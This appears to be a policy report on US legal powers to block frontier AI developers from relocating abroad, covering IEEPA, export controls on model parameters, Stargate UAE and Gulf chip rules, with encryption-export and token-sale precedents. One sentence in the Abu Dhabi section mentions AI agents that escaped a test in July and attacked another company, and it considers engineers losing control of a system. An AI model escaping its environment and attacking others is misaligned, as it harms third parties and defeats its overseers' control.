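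### Money

The federal government's main power over money comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that presidents mostly use for sanctions. *International Emergency Economic Powers*, as the law is titled in the U.S. Code, requires the president to first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then block transactions in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Anyone who deliberately breaks such an order faces up to 20 years in prison.

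The departing developer is American, so the government would need to find a foreign interest in its property. The move itself would create several, because the developer would have to lease land from Canadians, pay Canadian builders and perhaps transfer its shares to a new Canadian parent company. The act also covers foreign exchange dealings and the export of currency or securities. Foreign shareholders, such as Japan's SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, might give the government another ground, though a shareholder does not own the company's bank account.

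Freezing everything the developer owns would be harder than blocking those transactions. The government has frozen the assets of American charities that it accused of supporting terrorism. Some sued, and according to Brookings, the courts held that the constitutional limits on searches and seizures applied, so the government needed some judicial process before a freeze. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled this way in 2011 in a case about an Oregon charity. Woodruff expects asset freezes to be crippling but does not discuss this obstacle. Still, the government could stop a move to Toronto by blocking the payments to Canada, without freezing the payroll in San Francisco.

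Banks would make the order effective outside the US. Almost every major international bank wants to do business in the US, so few would handle a blocked company's money. New investors would also be scarce. A commenter on Redwood Research's essay cites venture capital investment in 2025 of $340 billion for the US, about 60 per cent of the world total, and $58 billion for Europe. A Gulf wealth fund might provide some of the missing money if its government were willing to quarrel with Washington.

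### Would a court accept the emergency?

The government's legal case is probably weakest on the source of the threat. An American law prompted the developer to leave, and the developer made that decision in San Francisco, so the threat looks domestic. Officials would have to describe it differently, for instance as foreign governments obtaining frontier models that the US could no longer protect.

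A president who wanted to block such a move would have a useful precedent. *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) recounts that after the main export control statute expired in 2001, presidents kept the controls going for the next 17 years under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). They declared that foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology was an emergency, a description that fits a frontier developer's departure fairly well. Just Security observed in 2020 that courts defer heavily to national security decisions of this kind, if anyone challenges them at all. Presidents also use IEEPA often. By 2021 it was the sole or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared since 1976, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

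In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided six days before Woodruff's essay, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. Woodruff thinks the ruling makes little difference to blocking a company's move, because that would be an outright prohibition rather than a tax. That is a fair reading of the decision. The majority reasoned that none of the verbs in the act covers raising revenue, but that they do cover "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", for example by prohibiting transactions.

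Chief Justice Roberts went further in a part of his opinion that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined. The three justices applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for executive actions of great economic or political importance, and refused to make an exception for emergencies. Roberts quoted an old warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) concludes that challengers can now raise the doctrine against export restrictions and sanctions too.

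The government still has the advantage in votes. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that three other justices in the majority thought the doctrine unnecessary because the ordinary meaning of "regulate" does not include taxing. The three dissenters would have allowed even the tariffs. A developer that persuaded Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would need two more votes, and the act's text covers prohibiting transfers much more than tariffs.

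The developer's best argument would be that such an order is novel. Woodruff cites the Biden administration's limits on American investment in Chinese chip companies as a precedent for using IEEPA in this way. Del Terzo considers those limits among the measures most vulnerable to challenge after the tariff ruling, because no president had used the act that way before and the president has no independent power over where Americans invest. Both points would apply to an order that kept an American company's money at home.

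Even a good legal case might succeed too late to help. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but left them in force during the appeals, so the first tariffs lasted about a year. A developer that spends billions of dollars on computing could not easily wait that long with its move half finished.

### Model parameters

A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, so parameters are much easier to move than chips. The law on them is also less settled.

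IEEPA may not cover model parameters at all. Congress barred the president from using the act to restrict the export of "information or informational materials" in any format, and gave examples from films to CD-ROMs. Del Terzo notes that courts relied on this exemption to block the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok under IEEPA. Woodruff lists model parameters among the things the government could block under IEEPA but doesn't mention the exemption. No court has decided whether parameters count as informational materials. They are stored information, but people run them like software rather than read them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, made the exemption argument in a lawsuit against the June directive.

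The exemption does not cover material that the government already controls under certain export provisions. The version in the U.S. Code still cites sections of an export statute that Congress largely repealed in 2018, so lawyers could argue about whether newer controls count.

Export rules offer a better basis for blocking a move. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the parameters of the most capable closed models. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule would have barred sending these parameters to the most restricted countries, and elsewhere would have let only companies based in favoured countries store them, in data centres with strict security. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule. So when Woodruff wrote that moving a developer's intellectual property would be illegal,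 a commenter reasonably replied that no export rule seemed to cover model parameters.

The June directive, which also covered taking the two models out of the country, showed how quickly Commerce could try to fill that gap. Bloomberg later published the letter, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies its two legal grounds. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and that rule would be hard to apply to a developer's own office in Toronto.

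It is uncertain whether using a chatbot counts as an export, but that doubt would not arise if the developer tried to take a copy of the parameters abroad. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls parameters the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself.

The letter would work only if it arrived before the developer sent the copy abroad. If the developer sent its parameters to Toronto the night before its announcement, it might have broken no rule, and Commerce could not get them back. The developer would then have a very good model but lack the chips to train the next one. At the current pace of releases, its rivals in San Francisco would probably overtake it within a year.

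### Staff

None of these laws can keep engineers in the country. IEEPA expressly exempts the ordinary costs of travel, including living expenses abroad. Woodruff accepts that people could leave with their own money, but thinks what they remember would probably not be enough for them to compete with the developers they left.

Anthropic's history suggests that people's knowledge matters more than a company's code and models. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 without OpenAI's code or models, and within about three years it had a model that rivaled OpenAI's best. But they relied on American investors and computers. Engineers who founded a new company in Toronto could do the same only if the US let them buy chips.

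Washington has so far let such companies buy American chips. A commenter gives the example of Mistral, which was founded by former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind. Its founders were already working in Paris, so they did not have to emigrate. Woodruff replied that politicians could act more easily against a mass exodus than against the trickle of people to Mistral. That is probably true, but staff who left one by one might therefore attract little attention until their new company had become a serious competitor.

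The US government can restrict what Americans do abroad in some fields. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for Americans, wherever they live, who help make advanced chips in China, and several equipment makers withdrew American staff within days. The law ties this power mainly to weapons and foreign military or intelligence services, so it would be hard to use against engineers at a commercial AI company in Canada. Engineers who took their employer's files with them, however, would be committing theft of trade secrets.

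### Would the president block the move?

Woodruff argues separately that the government would block a move, which is a forecast about politics, whereas the claim that it could is mostly about law. Woodruff compares the departure of a frontier developer to Lockheed Martin, the weapons manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada, and expects huge news coverage and officials who feel they must act. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan already called American dominance in AI a national security imperative. Canada's friendship with the US might not help the developer much, since the US has put heavy pressure on allies before, for instance to make European companies comply with its sanctions on Iran.

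President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China is the evidence hardest to reconcile with the forecast. If he put sales ahead of the American lead in that case, he might do so again. Woodruff treats the decision as weak evidence that the administration is more permissive than expected. Chip sales bring profits and taxes to the US, and a president can stop them later, whereas it is hard to make a company come back.

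The June directive, which came four months after the essay, supports Woodruff's side. A government that would not let a Canadian use Fable 5 is unlikely to let Anthropic take the model to Canada. Still, the directive lasted less than three weeks, and another president might take a different view.

A slow departure would be harder to stop. A developer could open a laboratory in Toronto, build its next data centres abroad and let its American offices shrink, without announcing that it was leaving. Woodruff expects a backlash against this too, but there might never be a day when the president had to decide whether to stop it. An analyst quoted in Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) warned that sweeping controls risk "pushing innovation offshore", which could easily happen gradually.

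The developer would also need somewhere to go. One commenter counts only the US, China and the EU as real powers, and thinks Canada depends too much on trade with the US to resist American pressure. Woodruff replies that hosting near-human AI might make a country more independent. It might, but the developer would first have to finish building that AI in Canada, without the chips the US was withholding.

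### What this does to threats

Woodruff concludes that if the president can block an exit, a company's threat to leave the country should not worry Congress much. This seems right for a sudden, complete departure. A senator who is told that a testing law will drive OpenAI to Canada can answer that the president has the power to block the move.

But the president may not want to stop a company from leaving. Congress would pass the testing law, but the executive holds the powers over exports and transactions. If the president disliked the law and sympathised with the company, its threat to leave would become somewhat more credible again. Congress could prevent this by including the restrictions on relocation in the same statute.

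Leaving might also not free the developer from the law, just as leaving California would not have freed it from SB 1047. Congress could apply its testing rules to every frontier model sold in the United States. To escape them, the developer would have to give up its American customers as well as its American computers. It could more plausibly threaten to put its next data centre or its next thousand jobs abroad, since it could do either without leaving.

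### A government that companies cannot leave

Woodruff imagines several reasons why a developer might want to leave the United States, including safety regulation, democratic backsliding and officials using government power as a weapon against companies. The same export rules and emergency powers would stop the developer from leaving in all of these cases.

Rozenshtein wrote that after Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, the June directive at worst looked to the company like part of a vindictive campaign. The Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech*, a libertarian opinion piece, told AI companies to move abroad, which they can't do if Woodruff is right.

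The law limits what a president could do to a developer that had to stay. IEEPA allows confiscation only of foreign property, and only in connection with armed hostilities or an attack. Woodruff adds that a president cannot seize a private company without Congress, and that the parts of the Defense Production Act that would have allowed it have expired. So the government could more easily keep a developer in the country than take it over. Officials could still make smaller demands, such as dropping a restriction on military use, and a developer that could not leave would have one less way to resist.

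Employees would be freer to leave than their employer. If officials treated a developer badly enough, its best engineers could resign and move to London or Toronto, leaving the government with chips that fewer people knew how to use. That risk gives officials a reason for restraint, but it does little to help the company's owners.

IEEPA offers a company little protection. If the company sued, the government could show the judge classified evidence that the company's lawyers never saw. In practice, Congress can end an emergency only with enough votes to override a veto. Goitein and Boyle (2020), two Brennan Center lawyers, proposed requiring the government to get a warrant before freezing an American's assets, and to give detailed reasons and a hearing when it imposes other sanctions. The libertarian Cato Institute also wants warrants, and would let each new emergency under the act expire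 after 90 days unless Congress approved it. Under these rules, a president could still stop a developer from shipping its chips to Toronto, but would need a judge's approval to freeze its assets and Congress's approval to extend the emergency past 90 days.

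## American AI data centres in the Gulf and other allied countries

A developer can keep its head office in San Francisco and still train models in Abu Dhabi, serve customers from data centres in Tokyo or hire researchers in London. Moving some work abroad is much easier than leaving the United States entirely, which Redwood Research thinks the president could block. One reason is that the US government has encouraged these partial moves. The best-known example is Stargate UAE, a cluster of data centres that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI near Abu Dhabi.

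### Stargate UAE

The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the project in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the first phase as a one-gigawatt data centre on a five-gigawatt campus. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in OpenAI's American data centres in return for advanced US technology, including Nvidia's chips.

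According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them. The industry directory Baxtel's entry *OpenAI*, however, lists OpenAI and Oracle as the operators.

In mid-November 2026 Epoch AI still estimated that no capacity was running. It expected the first 200 megawatts in December and the full gigawatt in early 2028, though its latest satellite image was a year old. Khazna, the G42-backed company constructing the buildings, also promised the first 200 megawatts by the end of 2026, according to *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues).

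Iranian attacks and threats have made the rest of the plan less certain. In March, Iran's attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April its armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reports that Emirati officials now expect to spread the later phases across the country and may put some facilities underground. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

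OpenAI's American sites are much bigger. The table gives computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. The American figures come from Epoch AI's April 2026 survey, *OpenAI Stargate*, except for the New Mexico projection, which comes from its *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

| Site | Running | Planned | Expected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first gigawatt | None (November 2026) | 2.0 million | Early 2028 |
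| Abilene, Texas | 0.5 million (April 2026) | 1.0 million | Late 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | None (April 2026) | 5.1 million | Late 2028 |
| All seven US Stargate sites | 0.5 million (April 2026) | About 20 million | 2029 |

On these projections, the UAE site would have about a tenth of the computing power of the seven American sites together, which is still enough to train a frontier model. The first 200 megawatts should hold about 250,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed for ordinary 16-bit training, they would pass SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

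### Who may receive the chips

Until July 2026 the US government had to approve every sale of advanced AI chips to the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department licensed 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors for G42 and its Saudi counterpart, Humain, enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that Commerce attached security and reporting conditions and granted the licences only after pressing the UAE to keep its investment promises. By July 2026 only a first batch had reached G42.

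That month Commerce published a rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), that keeps the licence requirement but exempts a list of recipients. The list includes Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not on the list, but others can apply, and Commerce is supposed to decide within 30 days.

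G42 and Core42 lose their chip exemption on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies by then. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that US investors will own most of G42. If that happens, Congress could regulate G42 as an American company wherever it trains its models.

Just Security describes the July rule as giving G42 and the Emirati government "near-unfettered access" to American AI technology. This is close to right for those recipients, but other Emirati buyers, including state-owned companies, still need a licence. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) adds that the exemption does not override the rules on end uses and end users. A seller would still need permission if it knew the chips would train models for a Chinese company's military-intelligence work.

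The more serious criticism, from Just Security, is that the old licences limited Chinese companies' access to Emirati data centres over the internet, and this limit disappeared along with the licences. Commerce issued a new rule on remote access four months later.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its replacement

The US came close to limiting how much computing its companies could put abroad. In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Jenner & Block explain that the rule put almost no restrictions on chips for 18 close allies, including Britain. It barred chip exports to China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. For most other countries, including the UAE, it capped the number of chips they could import.

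A trusted American company could build beyond those caps if it kept at least half of its AI computing power in the US, at least 75 per cent in the US and the 18 allied countries combined, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. A company with a million chips could therefore have placed at most 70,000 in the UAE, but up to half a million across Britain and Japan.

These quotas never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It left the text in the regulations for another 18 months, which caused some confusion. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until the government submitted it to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes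 Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The office could not make Commerce enforce the old rule, so little changed.

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter (Gayed, 2026), reports that Commerce formally repealed the Diffusion Rule at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips that a data centre will use to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the recipient is a qualifying American company or its subsidiary.

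The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export rules, says the new rule aims to stop buyers from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries (BIS 2026). The rule should restore some of the limits on Chinese use of Emirati computers, depending on what "significant" means. The Diffusion Rule would have restricted American companies' expansion abroad, but the new rule gives them an advantage over local companies. An American cloud company can build in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs.

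### Which law follows the work

If OpenAI trained its next model in Abu Dhabi, it would have the same duties under SB 53 as if it had trained the model in Texas, because the law's definition of a frontier developer has no geographic limit. New York's law would apply once OpenAI offered the model to New Yorkers.

American export rules would still apply to the chips once they were in the UAE. Anyone sending them on to a restricted buyer would need US permission, and the Commerce Department has an export control officer in the country who works with the Emirati authorities to watch for diversion. This officer is the nearest thing to an American inspector on the site, but the job is to find out where the chips have gone and does not cover whether OpenAI tested its model properly.

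Federal law could also cover what an American company does abroad, if Congress wrote it that way. A judge in San Francisco can order an American company to stop doing something abroad and fine it at home if it refuses. But under *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court presumes that federal statutes apply only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. A testing law that did not mention foreign data centres might therefore not cover a training run in Abu Dhabi.

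If a testing law bound only the American parent company, a developer might try to assign its training runs to an Emirati subsidiary, so Congress would need to cover companies that an American developer controls. Most American sanctions bind a US company and its foreign branches but not subsidiaries it incorporates abroad, though those on Iran and Cuba bind the subsidiaries too.

The UAE controls the site itself. Emirati officials decide who may enter the building, so American inspectors would need their consent, and Emirati police could seize the servers. The Emirati government would also be supervising a company that its own national security adviser controls, so it might be reluctant to let foreign inspectors in or to report an accident to them.

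This would matter most in an emergency. If OpenAI were running a test in Abu Dhabi and its agents escaped and attacked another company, as they did in July, California could sue OpenAI in San Francisco, and OpenAI's engineers could probably shut the test down remotely. But if the engineers had lost control of the system, somebody in Abu Dhabi would have to cut the power.

G42 could also train its own model on the same kind of chips in the next building. SB 53 as written would cover G42, but California would have little practical power over an Emirati company with no business in the state. Washington could threaten G42's chip supply, although the current exemption does not depend on how G42 tests its models.

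To serve customers from Abu Dhabi, OpenAI would have to copy a model's parameters there. The Diffusion Rule's limits on storing parameters abroad are gone, so Commerce would need another way to control this, such as a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June. American police could still obtain customers' data, because under the CLOUD Act of 2018 a US warrant can make an American cloud provider hand over data it controls, even if it stores the data abroad. Emirati police could go to the data centre itself, so storing data there exposes it to both governments.

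Researchers who work abroad come largely under local employment law. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. SB 53's protection for safety staff who report a danger is part of California's labour code, which courts normally apply to work done in the state. An engineer dismissed in London for raising an alarm would probably have to rely on British whistleblowing law. The company would still have to report the danger to California if it met SB 53's definition of a critical incident.

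### Chinese customers in Singapore

Customers can also move, or buy through a subsidiary in another country. In the summer of 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had sold AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The parent companies are all on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) explains that the sales were legal because the list mainly restricts military procurement and export law did not stop a subsidiary from buying access to a model.

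The rules on chips are stricter. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it is. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary therefore could not buy a leading Nvidia chip without a US licence, but it could pay for answers from an American model running on thousands of them. It is unclear whether November's rule on remote computing changes this, since a customer who sends questions to a finished model is not renting computers in the usual sense.

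For now, each developer largely sets its own policy. Google allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong but forbids customers from using them for distillation. OpenAI blocks Hong Kong and serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thinks it can enforce its terms. In June it suspended Alibaba-linked users it suspected of distillation. Since September 2025, Anthropic's terms have excluded companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate.

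The Atlantic Council wants companies to check who ultimately owns their customers, including those who buy through resellers. These checks would catch a subsidiary that gave its real name, but not a customer who lied. In June Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to extract nearly 29 million exchanges from Claude.

### Britain and Japan

Britain and Japan both want American developers to build and hire in their countries, and neither had strict rules for frontier models at the end of 2025. Britain had no general AI statute. Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but its government had not introduced a bill. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but only if the developers agree.

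Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is mostly about encouraging AI research and use. Companies must try to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful cases and give advice, but the Act sets no fines. A developer that wanted to avoid writing a safety framework would face fewer requirements in either country than in California, although SB 53 would still bind it.

Japan and Britain differ more on copyright. Japan lets companies copy published works to train AI, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Britain's exception for this kind of copying covers only non-commercial research, so a commercial developer that trains there needs permission or another defence. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, in the English High Court, but dropped its claim about training during the 2025 trial because it lacked evidence that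 the training had taken place in Britain. Unlike SB 53, Britain's copyright law depends on where the computers are, which gives a developer a reason to keep them out of Britain.

Neither government is likely to become much stricter on its own while it depends on American models. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) expects Washington to offer allies different levels of access, and expects Britain and Japan to bargain for better models and shorter delays. A country asking for early access to a model is less able to threaten its developer with fines.

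### Why companies build abroad

Little evidence suggests that American safety rules have driven any of this building. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE four months before California enacted SB 53, and there was no federal testing law at the time. The American government helped to arrange the project, and most of OpenAI's planned capacity is in the US. Neither Just Security nor Fattah and colleagues give safety regulation as a motive.

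Both cite energy and money instead. The Gulf states offer cheap power and plenty of land, though even their power supply is limited. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. According to Just Security, the Gulf's main advantage before the war was speed, although it estimates that connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE, only slightly less than the two years it took in the US. If the war added six months, raised non-computing construction costs by a tenth and required modest war insurance, an Emirati site would probably earn less than an American one.

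OpenAI has other reasons to stay on good terms with Abu Dhabi. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) describes new agreements with the government, state investors and energy companies there. Gulf funds were also reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI has meanwhile pulled back from other foreign Stargate sites, which it would hardly have done if its main aim were to get its computers out of the US.

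Some American rules push data centres elsewhere, but they govern land use, not AI safety. Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI's partner SoftBank has a site, has banned future data centres, and the Michigan site has met local opposition. A developer can usually get around a local ban by building in another county.

A much stricter safety law could change these incentives. If Congress limited training runs only at data centres in the United States, OpenAI could move a run to Abu Dhabi without moving its headquarters or shipping any chips, because the chips would already be there. A law that covered American developers and the companies they control, wherever they trained, would remove most of the advantage of moving, though American inspectors would still need the host country's permission to enter.

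## Encryption software and token sales: two industries that moved work abroad

Companies have gone abroad before to get round American rules. In the 1990s, US software companies sold encryption made in Switzerland and Australia because they could not export their own. Twenty years later, sales of crypto tokens grew faster in Europe than elsewhere after the US securities regulator said federal law covered many of them. Some work moved, or seemed to, in both cases, whereas most talk of AI companies leaving California has not led to a move.

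### The 40-bit limit

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long number, can read it. An attacker can try every possible key, so a product's strength depends partly on the key's length in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys, and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys.

The US government treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed the State Department's permission to export it. From 1992 they could fairly easily export ordinary software with keys of up to 40 bits. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found no analysis behind that limit and described it as most likely a political compromise. Banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies could often get stronger encryption.

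The encryption in exported software soon became easy to break. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to find a 40-bit key in eight days. By January 1997, finding a key of that length took three and a half hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*.

The rule covered only exports, so Americans could make, buy and import any encryption they liked. But companies disliked maintaining two versions of a product, so many Americans got the weak version too. Netscape sold a strong version of its web browser in American shops, but far more Americans used the downloadable version, which had the weaker encryption allowed for export.

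### Three companies that went abroad

Sun Microsystems, a Californian computer maker, made the first attempt in May 1997, when it announced that it would sell foreign customers a security program written by Elvis+, a Moscow company founded by former Soviet space scientists. CNNfn's *Sun may evade U.S. ban* (1997) reported that the program used 128-bit keys. Elvis+ had worked from a protocol that Sun had already published, and distributors outside the US would ship the product, so nothing would leave the country. The trade group CCIA welcomed the deal in *Sun's Crypto Deal With Russian Company is Clear Evidence that U.S. Encryption* (1997) as proof that the export policy was unworkable.

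Sun's Russian encryption product missed its August launch. In *Sun's Delivery Of Russian Crypto Is Delayed*, the law firm Steptoe thought the plan was not plainly illegal, but warned that any help from Sun's engineers could count as controlled technical assistance. The National Security Agency asked for the source code, and the Commerce Department opened an inquiry. The inquiry was still holding up the product after nine months, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in *Sun to hold Elvis+ export* (EKR, 1998). Sun's lawyers had advised that the company needed no permission, but it sold a lot of computers to the federal government and wanted to be a "good citizen". The executive who had led the project resigned and started a security company in Europe with the founder of Elvis+, taking on much of the Elvis+ development team.

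Network Associates, another Californian company, was bolder. It owned PGP, a well-known encryption program, and could legally publish PGP's source code because the US Constitution protects free speech. A Swiss company, cnlab, built a product from the published code, and Network Associates' European subsidiary began selling it in March 1998. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export rules, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Network Associates Crafts Overseas Deal to Sell Encryption* that he was looking at the deal very closely. He also conceded that the company had broken no rule if it had supplied only published code, and that penalties against a foreign company were hard to enforce.

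RSA Data Security got the Commerce Department's approval first. In January 1999 it opened a subsidiary in Brisbane and hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson, two Australians who had written a free program for encrypting web traffic. American Banker's *Australia deal sets stage for RSA encryption parley* reported that the approval took months of negotiation. According to Bellovin (1999), in *RSA's Australian deal*, the department's main condition was that no American technology or staff could be involved in making the product.

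RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, argued that the company had to move production offshore to compete with rivals such as Ireland's Baltimore Technologies, according to Tech Monitor. But no American employee could work on the Australian product, so RSA had in effect started a second product line with new people rather than moving existing production. Its headquarters stayed in San Mateo, and Sun and Network Associates also stayed in California.

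### How much business went abroad

The most cited evidence on foreign competition is a count of foreign encryption products. The security company Trusted Information Systems had found 656 by December 1997. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) updated the count in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* and found 805, from 35 countries. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the 805 products used strong algorithms.

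The survey shows that foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere, but it is weak evidence that American rules caused the growth. It counted products rather than sales, and some of the increase came from a more thorough search. Mexico's total rose from one to six because the researchers discovered a company that had existed since 1996. Americans for Computer Privacy, an advocacy group, paid for part of the work. The National Research Council read the brochures from an earlier round and found some alarming products, including a British one that accepted a single-character key, but it did not think American products were necessarily more secure.

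In 1996 the Council concluded that foreign companies had "yet to fill the void" left by American products, but some later did. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in exported American browsers. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half of Europe's internet banking market, according to a federal advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue but had helped it win the rest. The American industry probably lost more to companies like Brokat than to a small office in Brisbane.

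Nobody knew how big the loss was. One think tank predicted that the controls would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of a hundred.

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the government gave way in stages. In late 1996 it began allowing exports of encryption with 56-bit keys if the manufacturer promised to develop a way of recovering users' keys, a condition it dropped in 1998. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* opened most foreign commercial markets to encryption of any strength, after a technical review. The bureau's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* says the government kept the power to review sales to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

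The deals in Switzerland and Australia may have helped to end the controls by making them look futile, but the government was also under pressure from lobbying by industry and privacy groups and from a 1999 court defeat on free-speech grounds. In December 1999 Network Associates announced that it had a licence to export PGP directly to almost every country, so it no longer needed a Swiss version to reach its foreign customers.

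### Token sales after the DAO Report

An initial coin offering raises money for a project by selling digital tokens. The DAO, an investment fund run by software, sold such tokens in 2016. On 25 July 2017 the US securities regulator, the SEC, announced that it had concluded the tokens were securities, like shares (SEC, 2017). The DAO Report made no new law, but it warned other sellers that they might have to register their tokens or find an exemption.

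A seller that registered a company in Switzerland still had to keep American buyers out to escape US securities law. WilmerHale's *SEC Confirms Certain ICOs Are Securities Offerings; Regulators Renew Focus on Cryptocurrencies* quotes the report, which said the law covers "those who offer and sell securities in the United States".

Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, tested whether token sales shifted to Europe after the report. They combined a research database with records from websites that tracked token sales, and confirmed about 78 per cent of the projects in at least two sources. They counted the sales launched in each of eight regions in each month from January 2014 to December 2021, which gave 768 observations. The regions were Europe, Asia, North America, South America, Africa, Oceania, the Middle East and "Other".

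The study uses difference-in-differences to compare the change in the number of token sales in Europe after July 2017 with the average change in the other regions over the same months. This removes the effect of the worldwide boom and bust if the boom and bust alone would have changed sales by the same number in every region.

| | Before July 2017 | From July 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, sales a month | 2.60 | 18.67 | +16.07 |
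| Average of the other seven regions | 0.49 | 2.68 | +2.19 |
| Difference | | | +13.88 |

The main estimate is about 14 extra European sales a month, with a wide 95 per cent range of roughly 1 to 27. European sales showed no unusual trend in the year before the report, and the gap opened soon after it and lasted.

But 14 a month exaggerates the shift, because Europe was already by far the largest of the eight regions. A boom that multiplied sales equally everywhere would have added many more sales in Europe than in Africa. If European sales had grown at the same rate as sales elsewhere, Europe would have had about 14 a month after July 2017. It actually had nearly 19, about a third more. Sharma and colleagues also get about a third from a version of their model that compares growth rates, though they report this only in an appendix. Europe's share of all sales rose from 43 to 50 per cent.

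### Did the sales come from America?

When Sharma and colleagues ran the same test with North America as the affected region, they found a small increase of about 1.3 sales a month. If American sellers had moved to Europe, one would expect North America to have done worse than other regions. The study cannot show whether American sales would have grown faster without the report, and it does not track individual companies between countries.

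It also records where a seller registered, not where its staff worked. A team in San Francisco that set up a Swiss foundation would count as European. The study may therefore reflect changes in where sellers registered more than programmers moving.

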